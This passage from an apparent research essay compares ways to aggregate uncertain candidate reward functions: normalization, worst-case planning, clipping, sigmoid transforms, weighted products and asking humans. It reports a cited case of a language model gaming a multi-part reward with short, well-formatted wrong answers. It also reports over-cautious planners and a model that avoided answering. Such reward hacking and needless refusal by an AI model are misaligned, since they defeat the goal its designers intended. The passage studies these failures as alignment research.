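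One way to normalize the sampled reward functions is to give the initial state a reward of zero, which makes the robot stay where it is when the functions disagree widely. Another gives the average features from training a reward of zero, so that the robot falls back on behaviour like that in training. The last compares each route with the alternatives by subtracting the logarithm of the sum of e^reward over all routes from the route's reward.

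The training average did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between training and test maps. Only 5% of the test cells were new, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

Normalization uses a similar zero point when it subtracts each candidate's mean on P. The subtraction doesn't affect which option has the highest average across candidates, but it can change which has the best worst case. Suppose the candidates are x + 5y and x − 5y, y was about 0 in training, and the system arrives in a building where y is already 10. With zero at the training average, the worst case is x − 5|y|, so the system would give up as much as 50 units of task quality to remove all of y. With zero at the initial state, the worst case is x − 5|y − 10|, so the system leaves y alone. The training average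 is the better zero point if y measures spilled chemicals, but the initial state is better if y measures how many people are in the building.

Potential shaping causes a wider version of the same problem, because it also changes a candidate's values without changing how it ranks policies. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a grid world, training against the worst reward gave better worst-case returns when the method first removed shaping. In simulated robot tasks, performance also fell less as the rewards shifted further.

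### What caution costs

Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". In the example with A and B, choosing the familiar option loses 48 training standard deviations if B is right.

It also ignores the weights of the candidates in its sample, so an absurd candidate can block a plan as effectively as a probable one. A candidate with a weight of 0.001 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. The sample size therefore determines how improbable a candidate can be and still block a plan.

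A softer version keeps the weights. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) imagines an adversary who can make low rewards more probable but pays a KL penalty for doing so. For a set of weighted candidates, the resulting score is

−t ln Σ wₖe^(−Zₖ/t).

The combined score is close to the average when t is large and close to the worst case when t is small. With t = 1, the familiar option scores 2 and the novel one about 0.1. The novel option's score cannot exceed t ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1t, however much reward B gives it. With y = 10, the system picks the novel option only if t is above about 21.

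The formula limits how much an unlikely candidate can add to a score but not how much it can subtract. With t = 1, a candidate with a weight of 0.001 and a reward of −1,000 lowers the score to about −993 if the others give the option 0. Each candidate's zero point also still affects the score, because adding a constant c to one candidate's rewards is the same as multiplying its weight by e^(−c/t). Subtracting 50 from B's rewards at t = 1 therefore multiplies its weight by about 5 × 10²¹.

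A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggested blocking any plan that has at least a 5% chance of falling below some minimum utility. Under this rule, a very unlikely candidate can no longer block a plan by itself, even if it correctly rates the plan as disastrous. The commenter found the two arbitrary numbers inelegant. The minimum is also meaningless until every candidate has a scale and a zero point.

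### Limiting each candidate's contribution

Clipping replaces every normalized reward above a limit c with c, and every reward below −c with −c. A candidate with weight w can then change the difference between two options' scores by at most 2wc. With c = 5, B contributes at most 0.5 to any option, so the novel option scores 0.5 and the familiar one still scores 2.

Other rules flatten rewards gradually. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, transform rewards before adding them. In the version they chose, a reward r becomes ln(1 + r) if r is above zero and 2r if r is below zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−r)), is another possibility. It rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at r = 0.

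The table applies each rule to the normalized values of A and B. The last column gives the side effect at which the novel option would overtake the familiar one.

| Rule | Familiar option | Novel option | Side effect needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 2 | 5 | about 4 |
| Worst case | 2 | 0 | none is enough |
| Clipping at 5 | 2 | 0.5 | none is enough |
| Logarithm above zero | 1.1 | 0.4 | about 12,000 |
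| Sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.55 | none is enough |

These limits also understate stakes that really are high. If a candidate that penalizes the side effect, −y, replaces B at the same weight of 0.1, its normalized reward reaches −5 when y is only 0.05, and clipping treats every larger side effect as equally bad. The system would then accept a chemical spill of any size in exchange for about 0.6 standard deviations of task quality. The sigmoid has the same problem. The logarithmic rule avoids it because it does not limit losses, but for the same reason an absurd candidate can still block a plan.

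Limiting each reward doesn't stop several of them from outweighing one, either. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length, each scored from 0 to 1. The model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

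Yuan and colleagues raise the weights of rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. For one model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive weights. The format score, however, was 24 points lower with adaptive weights than with fixed ones. Raising the weight of a lagging reward makes sense when every reward is part of the goal. But if the rewards are rival hypotheses about the goal, a false candidate that no policy can satisfy would keep gaining weight because its score stays low.

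### Experiments with flattened rewards

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on the sum of an unchanged helpfulness reward and a transformed harmlessness reward. A larger model compared its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it judged the answers of the model trained with the transformation more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time.

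It is unclear whether the improvement came from flattening high rewards. With the logarithm but no extra penalty on low rewards, the model often avoided answering, and its helpfulness win rate dropped to 7%. With the extra penalty but no logarithm, it won 65% of the time on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, nearly the same average as the full method. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the settings by search and found the results somewhat sensitive to them.

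*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of transforming the output of a single reward model. Its own method sets the zero point by subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, then applies a sigmoid to the difference. The reference answer is usually written by the model before reinforcement learning. Versions with this subtraction consistently won more comparisons than versions without it. Fu and colleagues explain that early in training, when the model has most to learn, the subtraction puts rewards near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

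The figures below are win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of answers to instructions, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Untransformed | 0.1% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
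| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits move. As the model exploits the reward, the running mean rises and the limits rise with it. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the damage, which is a reason to compute clipping limits once and freeze them.

Applying a sigmoid to a reward function removes most of the gain from rare extremes, though it doesn't change which single answer scores highest. A policy that gets a reward of a million once in 100,000 answers and zero otherwise has an average reward of 10. After a sigmoid, those rare answers raise the average by only 0.000005.

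Fu and colleagues report that the method mainly keeps performance from collapsing and does little to improve the best model reached during training. The benefit was less evident for one of the four base models they tried. They used only one reward model, so the experiments don't test how flattening affects the balance between candidates.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski mentions another alternative, a weighted product in which each candidate's weight becomes an exponent:

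u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ.

Multiplying one candidate's utility by 100 multiplies the product for every option by the same number, so the candidates need no common scale. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the weighted sum of the logarithms. With even weights on paperclips and staples, a system dividing a fixed stock of material would therefore split it evenly. If some available option gives every candidate more than zero utility, the system would never reduce one candidate's utility to zero to benefit the others.

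But the utilities have to be positive, so each candidate needs a zero point. Suppose we measure A and B from an outcome with a task quality of −4 and no side effect. A gives the familiar and novel options 6 and 4, and raw B gives them 0.06 and 0.54. The products are about 3.8 and 3.3, so the system picks the familiar option, and would switch if the side effect passed about 45. Moving only A's zero point down to −40 changes its utilities to 42 and 40. These are proportionally much closer, so the system picks the novel option, as it does whenever A's zero point is below about −7.

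The product is also zero whenever an option's utility under any candidate is exactly zero, however good the option is under every other candidate. This is true even for a candidate with a weight of 0.001, which otherwise has almost no influence, since cutting its utility to a millionth lowers the product by only 1.4%. An absurd candidate can therefore rule out an excellent plan just because the plan falls at the zero point someone chose for that candidate.

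In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared averaging and multiplying property scores in drug design. They trained language models to improve some properties of a molecule while preserving others. The starting model succeeded 33.7% of the time. Training on the ordinary average of the scores lowered this to 24.2%, while training on their geometric mean, which is the product with equal weights, raised it to 39.7%.

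Passing each property through a sigmoid before multiplying them raised success to 48.9%. Gao and colleagues set the steepness of each sigmoid by how much improvement the task required, so each property was scaled by the task's requirements rather than by its spread in the data.

In a second version, they normalized each property separately within each group of four molecules. Averaging the normalized scores gave a success rate of 9.5%. Replacing the average with a smooth minimum, essentially the soft worst case with equal weights, raised it to 37.3%, and adding the sigmoids raised it to 47.0%. This is fairly direct evidence that equal spread doesn't make an average safe to optimize, though the divisors came from the current group and not from fixed training data. It is weaker evidence about rival hypotheses, because a drug has to meet all its requirements, but there is no need to satisfy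 a candidate reward function that is false.

### Asking when candidates disagree

Some disagreements between candidates are better settled by a person than by a formula. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant whose designer forgets to penalize overnight flights. In training the assistant never wrongly picks such a flight, so her reward function looks correct. The system in the paper asks her which reward function in a small set works best, choosing the sets for which her answers should be most informative. For example, it can set the penalty for stopovers to zero and make her compare a $6 overnight flight with an $8 daytime one, although neither is the best available.

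In simulations, small sets outperformed ordinary inverse reward design in new environments after as few as five questions. The system planned with the average of the remaining candidates, so the improvement came from learning more about the reward, not from caution.

This method would not have learned about lava, because an answer gives no information about the value of a feature that is absent from the environment in the question. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the system therefore asks about environments it meets in use and plans cautiously in the meantime. In simulation, it needed about 40 answers to reach the best behaviour when new features kept appearing, and at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

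The best cautious rule Liampas tried subtracted the variance of the candidates' rewards from their average, but the planner still often passed up safe, rewarding routes while the true reward was uncertain. A person would also have to answer each question separately for every environment. In both studies, a program with access to the true reward answered the questions. Real designers would find them much harder to answer.

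Asking is closely related to worst-case planning. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) considers a policy that picks one of two options or abstains. Planning for the worst shift in outcomes up to size α is equivalent to giving the policy a bonus of α/2 for abstaining, so abstaining is worth more when outcomes might shift more.

The system also needs a rule for when to ask. Asking whenever two candidates rank a pair of options differently requires neither a common scale nor a zero point. For normally distributed features, A and B disagree on only 1.6% of random training pairs, so the questions would be rare. But candidate C, which consists only of the side effect, disagrees with A on half of these pairs, so it would trigger a question in half of all choices even with a weight of 0.001. Ignoring small disagreements would reduce the number of questions, but deciding which ones are small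 requires a common scale.

Candidates that share a mistake, like the reward models that all favoured lists and long summaries, trigger no question at all.
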